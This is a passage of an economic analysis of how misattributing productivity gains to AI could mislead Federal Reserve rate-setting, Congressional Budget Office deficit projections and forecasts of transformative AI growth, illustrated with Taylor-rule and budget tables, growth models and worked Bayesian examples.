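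In the example, only two of the ten hours become output. If that fraction were typical, the 0.3 to 0.5 points a year implied by the survey would shrink to 0.1 or less. Nobody knows the true fraction, and it probably rises as managers learn what the tools can do and plan around them. Productivity growth could then pick up even if workers saved no more time than they do today.

### Estimates that age with the AI they tested

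Most of the experiments used AI that is now old. Peng and colleagues tested Copilot when it ran on a version of GPT-3, and Noy and Zhang's participants had access to ChatGPT-3.5. The ratings of which tasks are exposed to AI also date from 2023, although they make some allowance for software that developers had yet to build. Any estimate that uses these inputs therefore applies to AI of that generation.

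Merali's trend can be used to estimate how fast such numbers go out of date. If AI cut the time for a task by 27 percent in 2023, and better models cut the remaining time by 8 percent a year for three years, the saving would be about 43 percent by 2026. That alone would raise Acemoglu's total from 0.66 to about 1.1 percent. AI that completes whole projects without supervision could change the estimate by more, because it would also expose more tasks.

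Acemoglu has not raised his forecast much. In a July 2026 essay, which appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), he still expected AI to be able to take over less than 5 percent of work completely within ten years. He argues that firms adopt new technology slowly, and that AI is not yet reliable or general enough to do whole jobs. In October, however, he wrote that current models undoubtedly have "impressive capabilities", in posts collected in Gans's *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (2026).

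His example is the speech recognition program Dragon NaturallySpeaking, which was 95 percent accurate in 1997. Consumers got little from it for the next two decades because of corporate takeovers, a poor fit with the market and compatibility problems. Generative AI has spread much faster. According to the FRED Blog, 39 percent of employed American adults used it for work in a given week in the second quarter of 2026, up from 28 percent less than two years earlier.

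## How attribution errors mislead monetary and fiscal policy

Forecasts built from task-level savings put AI's contribution anywhere from less than 0.1 to more than 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth a year. The Federal Reserve decides on interest rates eight times a year, and Congress weighs taxes and spending against ten-year projections, so before economists can narrow that range, both have to assume something about how much of the recent pickup will last. They can go wrong by crediting AI with temporary growth or by dismissing lasting growth that AI has caused.

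### Why the cause matters to a central bank

The Fed needs to know AI's contribution because the cause of faster growth is one of the best clues to whether it will continue. If output per hour grows 0.7 percentage points a year faster than its old trend for three years, it ends up about 2 percent higher than the trend implied.

| Cause of the extra growth | Effect on what the economy can sustainably produce | Growth afterward |
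|---|---|---|
| Firms work the same staff and equipment harder | None | Old trend or lower |
| Firms adopt a tool that helps once | 2 percent higher | Old trend |
| AI keeps improving and spreading | 2 percent higher, and rising further | 0.7 points above the old trend |

The productivity figures for the three years are the same in every row, but the right interest rate is not.

### How trend growth enters interest-rate decisions

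Economists call the most that an economy can sustainably produce its potential output. The output gap is the percentage by which actual output is above or below potential. When the gap is positive, firms are competing for scarce workers and materials, and inflation tends to rise. Nobody can observe potential output, so economists estimate its growth, roughly as

growth of potential output = trend productivity growth + growth of potential hours

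Suppose output starts at its potential level and grows 2.7 percent a year while potential hours grow 0.5 percent, both close to the US averages since 2019. If trend productivity growth is still 1.5 percent, potential output grows 2.0 percent a year, and after three years the economy is producing 2.1 percent more than it can sustain. If the trend has risen to 2.2 percent, potential output also grows 2.7 percent a year and there is no gap. The difference between the two estimates of the gap grows by 0.7 percentage points each year.

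The trend also affects the neutral interest rate, the rate after inflation that neither stimulates the economy nor slows it. In the simplest textbook model,

neutral rate = ρ + σ × g

where ρ is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, g is the expected growth of income per head, and σ is how much they dislike uneven spending over time. If σ is 1, a lasting 0.7-point rise in growth raises the neutral rate by 0.7 points.

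A chair maker that expects sales to grow faster for years wants to borrow now for a bigger workshop. Its employees, expecting raises, save less and borrow more. Demand for loans rises before the extra income arrives, which pushes up interest rates.

A temporary productivity gain lowers the neutral rate, because people who expect productivity to fall back toward its old path save more while times are good. St. Louis Fed president Musalem argues that a short-lived gain tends to reduce inflation by lowering costs, which may allow lower interest rates. If the gain persists, however, the extra spending can outweigh the lower costs and require higher rates. The case for cutting rates is therefore weakest if AI's productivity gains last, as its enthusiasts expect.

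The link between growth and the neutral rate is looser in practice than in the formula. Musalem notes that AI could break the link if it replaces workers, because labor's share of income could fall and inequality could rise, which would push the neutral rate down.

A rule that the Stanford economist John Taylor proposed in 1993 combines both effects:

policy rate = neutral rate + inflation + 0.5 × (inflation − 2) + 0.5 × output gap

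The next table applies it to the example above, with inflation at the Fed's 2 percent target and a neutral rate that starts at 1 percent.

| What the Fed believes after three years | Neutral rate | Output gap | Policy rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before the pickup) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
| The trend is still 1.5 percent | 1.0 | 2.1 | 4.1 |
| The trend is 2.2 percent, and the neutral rate hasn't changed | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 |
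| The trend is 2.2 percent, and the neutral rate has risen with it | 1.7 | 0.0 | 3.7 |

Faster trend growth is a reason for the Fed to raise rates to less than 4.1 percent, but not to cut them below their starting level of 3 percent unless inflation falls below target.

In this example, if the Fed mistakenly assumes a 2.2 percent trend, its policy rate is about 0.4 percentage points too low after three years and 1 point too low after five. If the trend is real and the Fed dismisses it, the rate is too high by the same amounts.

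### Warsh's case for lower rates

Kevin Warsh, who became Fed chair in 2026, had argued that AI could make the economy much more efficient, letting it grow without worsening inflation and potentially allowing the Fed to lower rates. The Trump administration used the same argument to demand lower rates, according to Kitco News' *US budget deficit to grow to $1.853 trillion in FY2026, CBO says* (2026).

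The argument is partly right. A central bank that relies on an outdated estimate of potential output will see overheating where there is none, and will raise rates against growth that isn't causing inflation. But the argument accounts for the extra capacity and not for the rise in the neutral rate.

Soon after taking office, Warsh set up five task forces, including one on productivity and jobs. Its charge, quoted in the economics blog Money and Banking, is to assess the economic effects of new general-purpose technologies, including AI, to inform the Fed's policy decisions. The Fed's Board and the San Francisco Fed hosted a conference for the task force on November 16, according to the San Francisco Fed's announcement, *Productivity and Jobs Task Force Conference* (2026).

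Technology executives at the conference described major productivity gains, according to the Axios article *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Brown, 2026). The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen warned there that regulation could limit AI's economic impact. These speakers know the technology well, but they also sell it or invest in it. Most executives surveyed by Yotzov and his colleagues had seen no effect of AI on sales per employee.

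Warsh (2026) suggested in *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* that AI "could supercharge idea generation" and so keep growth well above its long-run average. The more AI raises sustained growth, the higher the neutral rate and the weaker the case for low interest rates.

Rugaber (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI's potential economic impact* that Warsh also spent more time than before on the risks, including widespread job losses and a fall in share prices if AI investments disappoint. Fed staff have begun to evaluate different scenarios. Warsh did not mention inflation, although many other Fed officials blame data center construction for faster price increases.

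### The objections from other Fed officials

Vice Chair Philip Jefferson discussed the neutral rate three days before the conference, in *Speech by Vice Chair Jefferson on new technology, old questions* (2026). He argued that permanently faster productivity growth may make firms want to invest more. Their demand for funds would then push interest rates up over time, even if inflation declined.

On November 19 Jefferson told a Brazilian central bank conference that AI affects demand and supply at different times. He said the data center boom is raising demand and inflation now, while productivity gains could lower inflation only "in the future". He did not say when that might happen, according to Schneider (2026) in *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*, a Reuters report.

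Musalem had made a similar case in May, comparing AI to a news shock, in which people spend more today because they expect to be richer later. In the Taylor rule example, if the trend really has risen to 2.2 percent but spending runs 1 percent ahead of the higher capacity, the policy rate should be 4.2 percent, up from 3 percent before the pickup.

Musalem argues that the Fed should resist this inflation now because policy that is too tight is easier to correct than policy that is too loose. If the productivity gains arrive and inflation eases, the Fed can lower rates. If the gains never arrive and the Fed has tolerated inflation, the public may stop believing that inflation will return to target. Lenders would then demand higher long-term rates, which would discourage the investment that low rates were meant to encourage.

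The same reasoning counters the claim that cheap credit would be justified because it speeds up AI investment. Musalem accepts that spending on research and new technology responds to financing costs. But the policy works only if the technology raises productivity growth and the Fed's interest rate meaningfully affects investment in it, and Musalem thinks both assumptions require a lot of faith.

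Waiting does more harm than this argument implies. If tight policy held output 1 percent below potential for two years, an economy of about $32 trillion would lose roughly $640 billion of goods and services, and some people would lose their jobs. Lowering rates afterward would not bring that output back. The Fed should therefore weigh how likely each mistake is as well as how easily it could reverse the mistake. The regime models' probabilities of faster trend growth run from 21 to 57 percent, which is too wide a range to settle how likely each mistake is.

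Current prices matter more to the Fed's next rate decision than the productivity trend does. A supply gain normally raises output and lowers prices, but US inflation accelerated in October, and Rugaber reports that smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record. Several Fed officials blame the data center boom, which has increased demand for chips, electronic components, electricity and copper. The Fed's policy rate stood at 3.75 to 4.00 percent in mid-November, and Schneider reported that officials would probably raise it by a quarter point at their December 8–9 meeting. Someone who believes in a higher productivity trend could still support that increase. The main counterargument is that a shortage of memory chips may be temporary, so its effect on prices could fade without Fed action.

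### The 1970s and the 1990s

In the 1970s the Fed overestimated how fast the economy could grow after productivity growth slowed. If officials had kept assuming the earlier 2.9 percent productivity growth after it fell to 1.5 percent, they would have overestimated potential output by about 7 percent after five years, and a Taylor rule based on that estimate would have set the policy rate 3.5 points too low.

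Their actual error was probably smaller than that, because officials did revise their estimates, but it was still large enough to matter. The economist Athanasios Orphanides argued in 1999 that such misjudgments of capacity were the main underlying cause of the decade's high inflation, according to Money and Banking. Musalem adds that officials blamed inflation on oil shocks and other causes outside the Fed's control. Inflation came down only after the Fed, under Paul Volcker, raised rates enough to cause a severe recession. Because the Fed had lost credibility, interest rates then stayed high long after inflation began to fall.

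In the 1990s, the Fed under Alan Greenspan correctly judged that information technology had raised trend productivity growth, and it did not raise rates even though the economy appeared to be producing above its potential. The official data gave little support for that judgment at the time, but statisticians later revised them upward.

The 1990s are the best precedent for trusting AI now, but Musalem points out that the Fed did not cut rates then to make room for the new technology. It kept the policy rate above 5 percent while core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, fell from around 3 percent toward 2. The rate after inflation was above 3 percent, much higher than in May 2026, when Musalem judged it to be below neutral. To match the 1990s with inflation at 3 percent, the Fed today would need a policy rate of more than 6 percent.

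The Fed did lower its rate in 1998, but in response to the financial crisis that had spread from Asia to Russia and Brazil. It was raising rates again within a year as the economy overheated. Two Fed officials of the time, Laurence Meyer and Al Broaddus, stressed that faster productivity growth raises interest rates, as Jefferson argues today.

Other forces held inflation down in the 1990s. Musalem lists falling budget deficits, lower military spending after the Cold War, expanding global trade and a recession in Asia that lowered commodity prices. These forces are now absent or reversed, so the same productivity gain would probably lower inflation less today.

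A single correct call is also weak evidence that officials' judgment is reliable. Money and Banking compared first estimates of the US output gap with current ones for 111 quarters since 1993. The average revision was 1.2 percentage points, and in 21 quarters the first estimate had the wrong sign. Every first estimate from 2002 to 2014 showed more slack than current estimates do, by an average of 1.5 points. Official estimates would show this pattern if they were slow to reflect the end of the computer boom.

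### Rules that depend less on the trend

Economists have looked for ways to set interest rates without a good estimate of potential output. Orphanides proposed responding to inflation and to changes in economic activity, because early estimates of the change in the output gap were about ten times more accurate than estimates of its level. A "difference rule" of this kind adjusts the policy rate from its current setting, so it needs neither the level of potential output nor the neutral rate.

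Difference rules are still vulnerable to errors about AI's contribution because they require an estimate of potential output growth, as Money and Banking acknowledges. With a weight of one-half on growth, a 0.7-point error in the trend would push the policy rate about 0.35 points further off course each year. The rule's response to inflation would correct some of this error, but only after inflation had moved away from target.

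Money and Banking recommends that the Fed move in small steps while the evidence is unclear and quickly once it is clear, and that it announce this plan in advance so that a sudden change doesn't surprise markets. The approach is sensible, but productivity data can take many years to confirm a change in trend, so the Fed may be late to move quickly.

### The budget office's AI adjustment

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that prepares budget projections for Congress, also has to estimate potential output. It bases the estimate mainly on the size of the labor force, the services the capital stock provides and TFP (CBO 2025).

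In January, CBO (2026) listed generative AI adoption among the forces supporting growth in 2027 and 2028. In its full outlook for 2026 to 2036, published in February, CBO (2026) projected faster productivity growth as businesses use AI more widely. Philip Luck writes for CSIS that this was the first time the agency had included such an adjustment in its baseline.

The adjustment adds only 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth, according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank. Over ten years, that makes output 1 percent higher than it would be without AI, according to Fortune's (2026) report on the outlook.

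CBO's addition of 0.1 points is near the bottom of the published forecasts, close to the 0.12 points of labor productivity growth that Acemoglu's estimate implies. The forecast reflects economic developments only up to December 3, 2025, so it leaves out the models and productivity data that have appeared since.

AI's contribution is hard to see in CBO's growth forecast because other changes offset it. Fortune reports that CBO halved its forecast of population growth to 0.3 percent a year, which means 2.4 million fewer working-age people by 2035. Luck worries that policymakers will count on AI to cover the cost of immigration restrictions and tariffs. If the AI gains don't arrive, those policies will be much more expensive than they look.

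### From a tenth of a point to trillions of dollars

Luck cites CBO's sensitivity analysis, which finds that a lasting change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth changes federal deficits by about $300 billion over ten years. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. If growth falls short by 0.1 points every year, GDP is 0.1 percent lower after one year and 1 percent lower after ten. With GDP starting at $32 trillion and growing 4 percent a year in dollar terms, the losses add up to about $2.3 trillion. Federal revenue is around 17.5 percent of GDP, so the government loses about $0.4 trillion. CBO's figure is probably lower because slower growth also reduces federal interest payments.

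That offset also limits the benefit if AI succeeds. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that interest rates will be higher than their average of the past decade, partly because of faster productivity growth. Federal debt is about as large as GDP, so every 0.1-percentage-point increase in the average interest rate on that debt eventually costs about $30 billion a year.

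Luck then considers the case where the pickup since 2022 came from firms shedding surplus workers, not from AI. If half of it reversed as hiring returned to normal, the government would borrow about $1.1 trillion more over the decade, and about $2.2 trillion more if the whole labor-driven part reversed. Dividing these sums by $300 billion gives the corresponding changes in growth, and the same rule gives the effect of errors in the other direction.

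| What happens | Change in productivity growth, points a year | Change in ten-year deficits |
|---|---|---|
| AI adds nothing, instead of 0.1 points | −0.1 | +$0.3 trillion |
| Half of the labor-driven pickup reverses | About −0.4 | +$1.1 trillion |
| All of the labor-driven pickup reverses | About −0.7 | +$2.2 trillion |
| AI adds 0.5 points, instead of 0.1 | +0.4 | −$1.2 trillion |

CBO's *How Changes in Economic Conditions Might Affect the Federal Budget* (2026) projects deficits totaling $24.4 trillion for the period, so even the largest error in the table is about 9 percent of that total.

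The $2.2 trillion figure is also accurate only if CBO assumed that the whole labor-driven pickup would last, which it probably didn't. CBO projects that potential output will grow 2.1 percent a year through 2030 and 1.8 percent afterward. If the labor force grows about as fast as the population, potential output per worker grows roughly 1.8 percent a year through 2030 and 1.5 percent afterward. These rates cover the whole economy and measure output per worker, not per hour, so they are not directly comparable with the 2.4 percent growth Luck starts from. But they suggest that CBO already expects part of the pickup to fade.

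The last row matters as much as the others. An AI contribution of 0.5 points is at the top of the range implied by workers' reports of time saved, and several forecasters expect more. If Congress raised taxes or cut programs to close a gap that AI was already closing, it would needlessly harm taxpayers and people who rely on those programs. Mistakes from overoptimism are probably harder to undo, because voters notice when a government withdraws a tax cut or benefit it could never afford.

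The Trump administration's growth forecast is more likely to be too optimistic. The administration expects growth of 3.0 percent a year, according to AEI, while CBO expects 1.8 percent. If all of the 1.2-point difference came from productivity, the rule would imply deficits about $3.6 trillion smaller than CBO projects. This estimate extrapolates from a rule meant for small changes, but it shows how much deficit projections can depend on assumed growth.

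Even a correct growth forecast could mislead Congress about revenue, because the rule assumes that growth brings the usual mix of wages and profits. US federal taxes generally fall more heavily on wages, so an AI boom that went mostly to profits would reduce deficits by less than the rule implies.

### What better data would change

Luck calls better measurement an inexpensive way to guard against these errors and recommends the AI DATA Act, a bipartisan Senate bill that would widen federal data collection on AI and require an annual report on AI's effects on the labor force. The report could help show whether AI or the end of labor hoarding explains the slow growth in hours. It would provide less information about output, so it could not measure AI's effect on productivity by itself.

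Money and Banking proposes filling that gap by linking records that already exist. The Census Bureau's biweekly survey of AI use draws on 1.2 million businesses, but nobody can match a firm's answers to its later prices, employment and output. Linking them would take a joint project by the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

With linked data, economists could run event studies on thousands of American firms and measure productivity directly instead of relying on executives' recollections. Price data would also show whether AI was lowering costs or moving sales from one firm to another. The studies would still have a "missing intercept" because comparing firms identifies AI's relative effects, not its effect on the whole economy.

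The blog also recommends that the St. Louis Fed regularly publish its measure of AI-assisted work hours and link it to economic outcomes. It suggests that the Fed name in advance the evidence that would change its mind, such as falling unit costs in the industries that use AI most, and report on that evidence regularly. Committing in advance would make it harder for officials to favor whichever indicator supports the interest rate they already want.

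Under their remaining proposal, which needs no new survey, the Fed would publish how far past estimates of potential output or the neutral rate had missed, and how often they had the wrong sign, whenever it used such an estimate. Someone arguing for a rate cut on the grounds that AI had raised potential output would then have to explain why the current estimate deserved more trust than those from 2002 to 2014.

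## How attribution errors mislead forecasts of transformative AI

People who forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy on the scale of the industrial revolution, disagree by tens of percentage points, while central bankers and budget forecasters disagree by tenths of a point. Both groups use the same productivity statistics. Some forecasters of transformative AI see the pickup in productivity growth since 2022 as the start of a takeoff, while others take AI's small measured effect as proof that no takeoff is coming.

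### Forecasts from 2.5 to 100 percent a year

Furman's forecast is near the low end. In July 2026 he told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that he expected US labor productivity growth to rise from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.5 percent, not the 10 percent that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. He also roughly estimated that AI had contributed perhaps 0.5 percentage points in total since 2019. Even if all of that came after ChatGPT's release, it would be about 0.14 points a year, less than a fifth of the acceleration since the 2010s.

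Other forecasts assume that AI will eventually do everything people do at work. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh modeled full automation in 2024 and found growth of about 18 percent a year and a collapse in wages. Korinek and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, cite that model as a benchmark for the most extreme of the scenarios they built for the AI company Anthropic. In that scenario GDP grows 15 percent a year, according to i-SCOOP, and by 2030 it is 32 percent larger than it would have been without AI.

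Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, quote higher figures. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10 to 15 percent, and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner 30 percent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100 percent a year. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. They recommend converting growth rates into levels before judging them, as in the last column.

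| Forecast or scenario | Growth, percent a year | Multiple of today's level after 15 years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Furman (labor productivity) | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| Moll and Imas, baseline | 4–5 | 1.8–2.1 |
| Anthropic's extreme scenario | 15 | 8 |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | 18 | 12 |
| Aschenbrenner | 30 | 51 |
| Douglas | 100 | 32,768 |

Between these groups, a RAND simulation finds that AI agents could make the economy grow 3.8 points faster between 2025 and 2045.

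### Weak links

US income per person has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years. Electricity, engines, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that time, and none changed the long-run rate. The economist Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet its user is not 100 million times more productive (summarized in the blog Conversable Economist, 2026).

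Jones (2026) explains this in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* with the idea of weak links. Production takes many different tasks, and the ones that machines do badly limit total output, just as the chair maker's full workshop kept its faster designers from raising output.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, put numbers on this. Suppose AI does some group of tasks in unlimited quantity at no cost, and those tasks now account for a share s of GDP. Output is then multiplied by

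(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

where σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. At 0, extra output from one task is useless without more of the others. At 1 or above, a single free task would be enough to make output infinite.

| Gain in GDP, percent | σ = 0.25 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI makes all software free (2 percent of GDP) | 0.7 | 2 | 6 |
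| AI makes all cognitive work free (a third of GDP) | 14 | 50 | 238 |

Jones and Tonetti use a σ of 0.3, which gives a gain of 18 percent from free cognitive work. That calculation holds the output of every other task fixed, so the replaced office workers stay idle. If they all moved into the remaining tasks and were as productive as the people already doing them, those tasks would produce 50 percent more and GDP would rise by nearly 80 percent.

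The two economists also simulate an economy in which automation speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines improve as fast as they have across US business since 1950, growth accelerates but reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth exceeds 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In this second simulation, income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need a person.

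### How growth explodes in a model

The infinite result comes from removing labor as a bottleneck. In an ordinary growth model, each additional machine adds less than the last, because the same number of workers has to run them all. If machines can do every task, that limit disappears, and

growth of capital = share of output invested × output per dollar of capital − depreciation

Jones and Tonetti assume that firms invest 20 percent of output, that capital loses 5 percent of its value a year, and that a dollar of capital initially produces about 40 cents of output a year. Capital then grows 3 percent a year (0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05). If better machines raise the 40 cents to 80 cents, capital grows 11 percent a year, and at $1.60 it grows 27 percent. Output grows at least as fast.

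Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, found that growth models consistently predict explosive growth once AI can replace people in most or all tasks. They put the chance of explosive growth this century at about even if automation becomes nearly complete. They consider bottlenecks from tasks that are hard to automate a poor objection, because the gains before reaching those bottlenecks would be enormous.

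Jones and his critics agree on more than their forecasts suggest, because growth also explodes in Jones and Tonetti's model once machines take over the last weak links. According to the literature review in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Davidson and colleagues find that growth explodes even with bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. The blog Bayesian Investor (2026), which expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, disagrees with Jones mainly about how soon automation will happen.

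Moll and Imas think AI's capabilities are already exploding, but they doubt that economic growth will follow soon. For that to happen, automation would have to spread quickly across the whole economy. People would have to keep spending heavily on what AI makes rather than shift their money to land, nursing or live sport. Buyers would need incomes, AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do little damage, and automated research would have to speed up technology dramatically. If each of these five conditions had an independent 70 percent chance, all five would hold only 17 percent of the time. The conditions probably tend to hold together, which would raise that figure.

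### Mistaking a cyclical pickup for a takeoff

The first mistaken inference is to extrapolate the rise in productivity growth. Suppose growth went from 1.5 to 2.3 percent over about four years. If it gains another 0.8 points every four years, it will reach 30 percent in nearly 140 years. If it instead keeps rising by about half every four years, it will reach 30 percent in 24 years. Both curves fit the data equally well, so the difference between the forecasts comes entirely from the choice of curve.

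The pickup in productivity growth may also be unrelated to the feedback that produces explosive growth in the models. Luck, writing for CSIS, attributes much of the pickup to firms shedding surplus staff, and the INSEAD economist Ilian Mihov told Yicai that the labor productivity growth of 2024 and 2025 did not come from TFP. Gains from shedding staff end once the surplus is gone, whereas a takeoff would need each round of automation to make the next one easier.

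Regime-switching models can be misread in a similar way. Using labor productivity data, the San Francisco Fed estimated a 57 percent chance of a high-growth regime, but "high growth" there means something like the late 1990s. A two-state model built on 70 years of ordinary data has no state for 10 percent growth, so it can't estimate how likely such growth is.

### Mistaking a small effect for a limit

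The second mistake is to infer from AI's small contribution so far that it can't transform the economy later. Many transformative paths would not have produced a large effect by now. Jones and Tonetti ran their business-wide simulation with three endings. In one, machines eventually do every task and growth explodes. In another, 3 percent of tasks always need people and growth ends up near 0.5 percent a year. The two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

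Rapid growth in AI's contribution can also be hard to detect at first. Suppose AI adds 0.1 percentage points to productivity growth this year and its contribution doubles every year. It would add 0.4 points two years from now, which ordinary noise would hide, and 3.2 points five years from now. The contribution may not keep doubling, but an estimate of 0.1 points this year doesn't rule that out.

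Soto and colleagues make the same point about the data for 2026. They note that firms' use of AI is still shallow, so the lack of a large national signal would not necessarily rule out later effects.

A recession could make this mistake more tempting. According to Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026), macroeconomists polled at the end of November considered a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next recession, though their most common guess was that the recession would start in 2029 or later. Such a collapse would lower GDP growth and seem to vindicate the skeptics, but it would be much stronger evidence about financing and expected profits than about what AI could eventually do.

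AI's small effect on productivity is evidence against forecasts that required a large one by now. The simulation in which all machines improve like computers starts with growth of 4.2 percent a year, well above recorded U.S. growth. The economy is not on that path today, though the path could still begin later.

### Counting past automation twice

The third mistake is to add AI's expected contribution to the old trend, as in 1.5 + 0.7 = 2.2 percent, because the old trend already includes automation. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while existing machines kept improving, TFP growth through 2023 would have been 87 percent lower, or about 0.2 percent a year instead of 1.2.

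AI may replace earlier kinds of automation instead of adding to them. Engineers who would have written ordinary software now build AI tools, and the easiest uses of older machines are running out. In the next table, hypothetical gains from automation account for 1.0 percentage point of a 1.5 percent productivity growth trend.

| Percentage points a year | Older automation | AI | Everything else | Total |
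|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older automation continues in full | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| AI displaces half of it | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| AI displaces most of it | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

AI's gross contribution is 0.7 percentage points in every row, but it raises growth by 0.7 points, 0.2 points or nothing, depending on the row. Conversable Economist suggests that the past 150 years may have resembled the last row, with a run of extraordinary inventions needed just to keep growth at 2 percent.

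The 87 percent figure is fragile. It depends on how quickly machines took over tasks, which Jones and Tonetti measured by asking ChatGPT to judge, year by year, which tasks businesses had automated. They call this measurement heroic. With a σ of 0.1 the lost share falls to 57 percent, and with 0.5 it rises to 134 percent, which looks impossible. The loss also takes decades to build up, so double counting matters more for a forecast of 2060 than for one of 2030.

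### Updating on one year of 2.4 percent growth

A Bayesian calculation like the one in the regime-switching example shows how much the latest figure should change the view of someone undecided between these forecasts. All the probabilities here are made up.

Suppose the modest forecast is that productivity grows 2.5 percent this year and every year. The transformative forecast is 3 percent this year, 6 percent in 2030 and 30 percent by 2040. Actual growth again varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The relative likelihood of observing 2.4 percent when a forecast is m is

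exp(−(2.4 − m)² ÷ (2 × 1.5²))

The relative likelihood is 0.998 under the modest forecast and 0.923 under the transformative one, a ratio of 0.93. Someone who gave the transformative forecast a 10 percent chance has odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 0.93 lowers the chance to 9.3 percent. Someone who started at 50 percent ends at 48 percent.

The answer changes if the transformative forecast called for faster growth already.

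| Growth expected this year under the transformative forecast, percent | Ratio | Chance after seeing 2.4 percent, starting at 10 | Starting at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.93 | 9.3 | 48 |
| 4.2 | 0.49 | 5.1 | 33 |
| 6.0 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 5 |

The data are therefore weak evidence about a takeoff in the 2030s but strong evidence about one that should have begun by now. That could change quickly. If growth reached 6 percent in 2030, that one year would raise a forecaster's probability of a takeoff from 10 percent to 63 percent, although a rebound from a recession could also produce growth that high.

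Anthropic's economists think the next year or two could reveal which scenario is unfolding, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). That is surely right for the extreme scenario. But in the middle scenario, the economy grows at twice its normal rate, or roughly 2 points faster. If GDP growth is as noisy as productivity growth, that excess would be just under two standard errors after two years of data. Fortune (2026) also notes that the scenario model leaves out business cycles, so real data will be harder to match to a scenario than the model's smooth lines suggest.

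### Fast capabilities, slow statistics

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the length of the tasks leading AI models can complete has doubled about every seven months since 2019. That is more than a thousandfold increase in six years, but productivity growth has risen by less than one percentage point.

AI's effect on productivity may be delayed. Furman divides firms into three groups. Some have become less productive for now, because they hired people to work out how to use AI but have gained little from it so far. Most have not used AI on any scale. Perhaps 10 percent have learned how to use it and gained a lot. He argues that productivity would keep rising even if AI stopped improving, since firms use only a small part of what it can already do. Researchers at Brookings likewise expect any lasting effect to take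 years to appear in output or productivity data.

The other explanation is that the limits are real. The best evidence for this is Jones's comparison with computing power. Computers became vastly cheaper and nearly every firm adopted them, but growth stayed near 2 percent.

Firms that have used AI thoroughly for several years can help tell the explanations apart. If delay is the problem, their total output per hour should rise well above that of similar firms. If weak links are the problem, AI will transform a few of their tasks, but sales, approvals or physical work will then hold them back. Furman's 10 percent of firms fit the first explanation, but they may be the ones with the fewest weak links. Both explanations could also be right, with delay causing the gap now and weak links causing it in 2040.

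### Signals that could come earlier

Soto and colleagues, the Federal Reserve economists, published a list of indicators in July 2026.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Capabilities and costs | Length of tasks AI can complete, cost of AI chips, Korean memory-chip export prices |
| Investment and adoption | Technology firms' capital spending, data center construction, the Census Bureau's survey of AI use |
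| Productivity and labor | Productivity by AI exposure, youth unemployment, layoffs and job openings in information |

The first two groups change earliest but are the least useful for telling the forecasts apart, because AI could become cheap and widespread under either Furman's forecast or Aschenbrenner's. The third group is more relevant to the question. Soto and colleagues name a widening productivity gap between the industries most and least exposed to AI as a sign of broader change. As of July, they judged that the economy was still in a buildout phase and that the gap was fairly steady.

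Faster expected growth raises the neutral rate, so if investors believed in a takeoff, long-term interest rates after inflation should rise, possibly years before growth does. But suppose bond investors see a 10 percent chance that growth will be 10 percentage points faster in years six through ten. In the simple textbook model, with σ (here, the dislike of uneven spending) equal to 1, the ten-year rate would rise by only 0.5 points (0.10 × 10 × ½). Government borrowing or inflation fears could easily cause or hide a change of that size. In a University of Chicago poll reported in the American Action Forum's *The Daily Dish*, almost 60 percent of economists thought AI would lower the neutral rate and inflation by less than 0.2 points over two years.

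**AI companies' revenue.** Carollo and colleagues find that firms making AI models have grown extremely fast and now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. Revenue is harder to fake than survey answers, because customers rarely keep paying for tools that don't help them. Growth of 30 percent would add nearly $10 trillion in one year to a $32 trillion economy, and AI companies would very likely earn trillions of dollars if that happened. If they aren't earning that much in the early 2030s, that would be strong evidence against a takeoff. Revenue on that scale would not prove one, since a company's spending on AI may simply replace what it used to pay a supplier.

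The explosive forecasts depend on AI speeding up its own development, and i-SCOOP notes that Anthropic's extreme scenario probably requires this. Signs of such a speedup should appear inside AI companies long before they appear in GDP. Jones's objection applies more strongly to this signal than to the others, because research has weak links of its own. Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. The useful measure is therefore how much faster whole research projects finish, not how much code AI writes.

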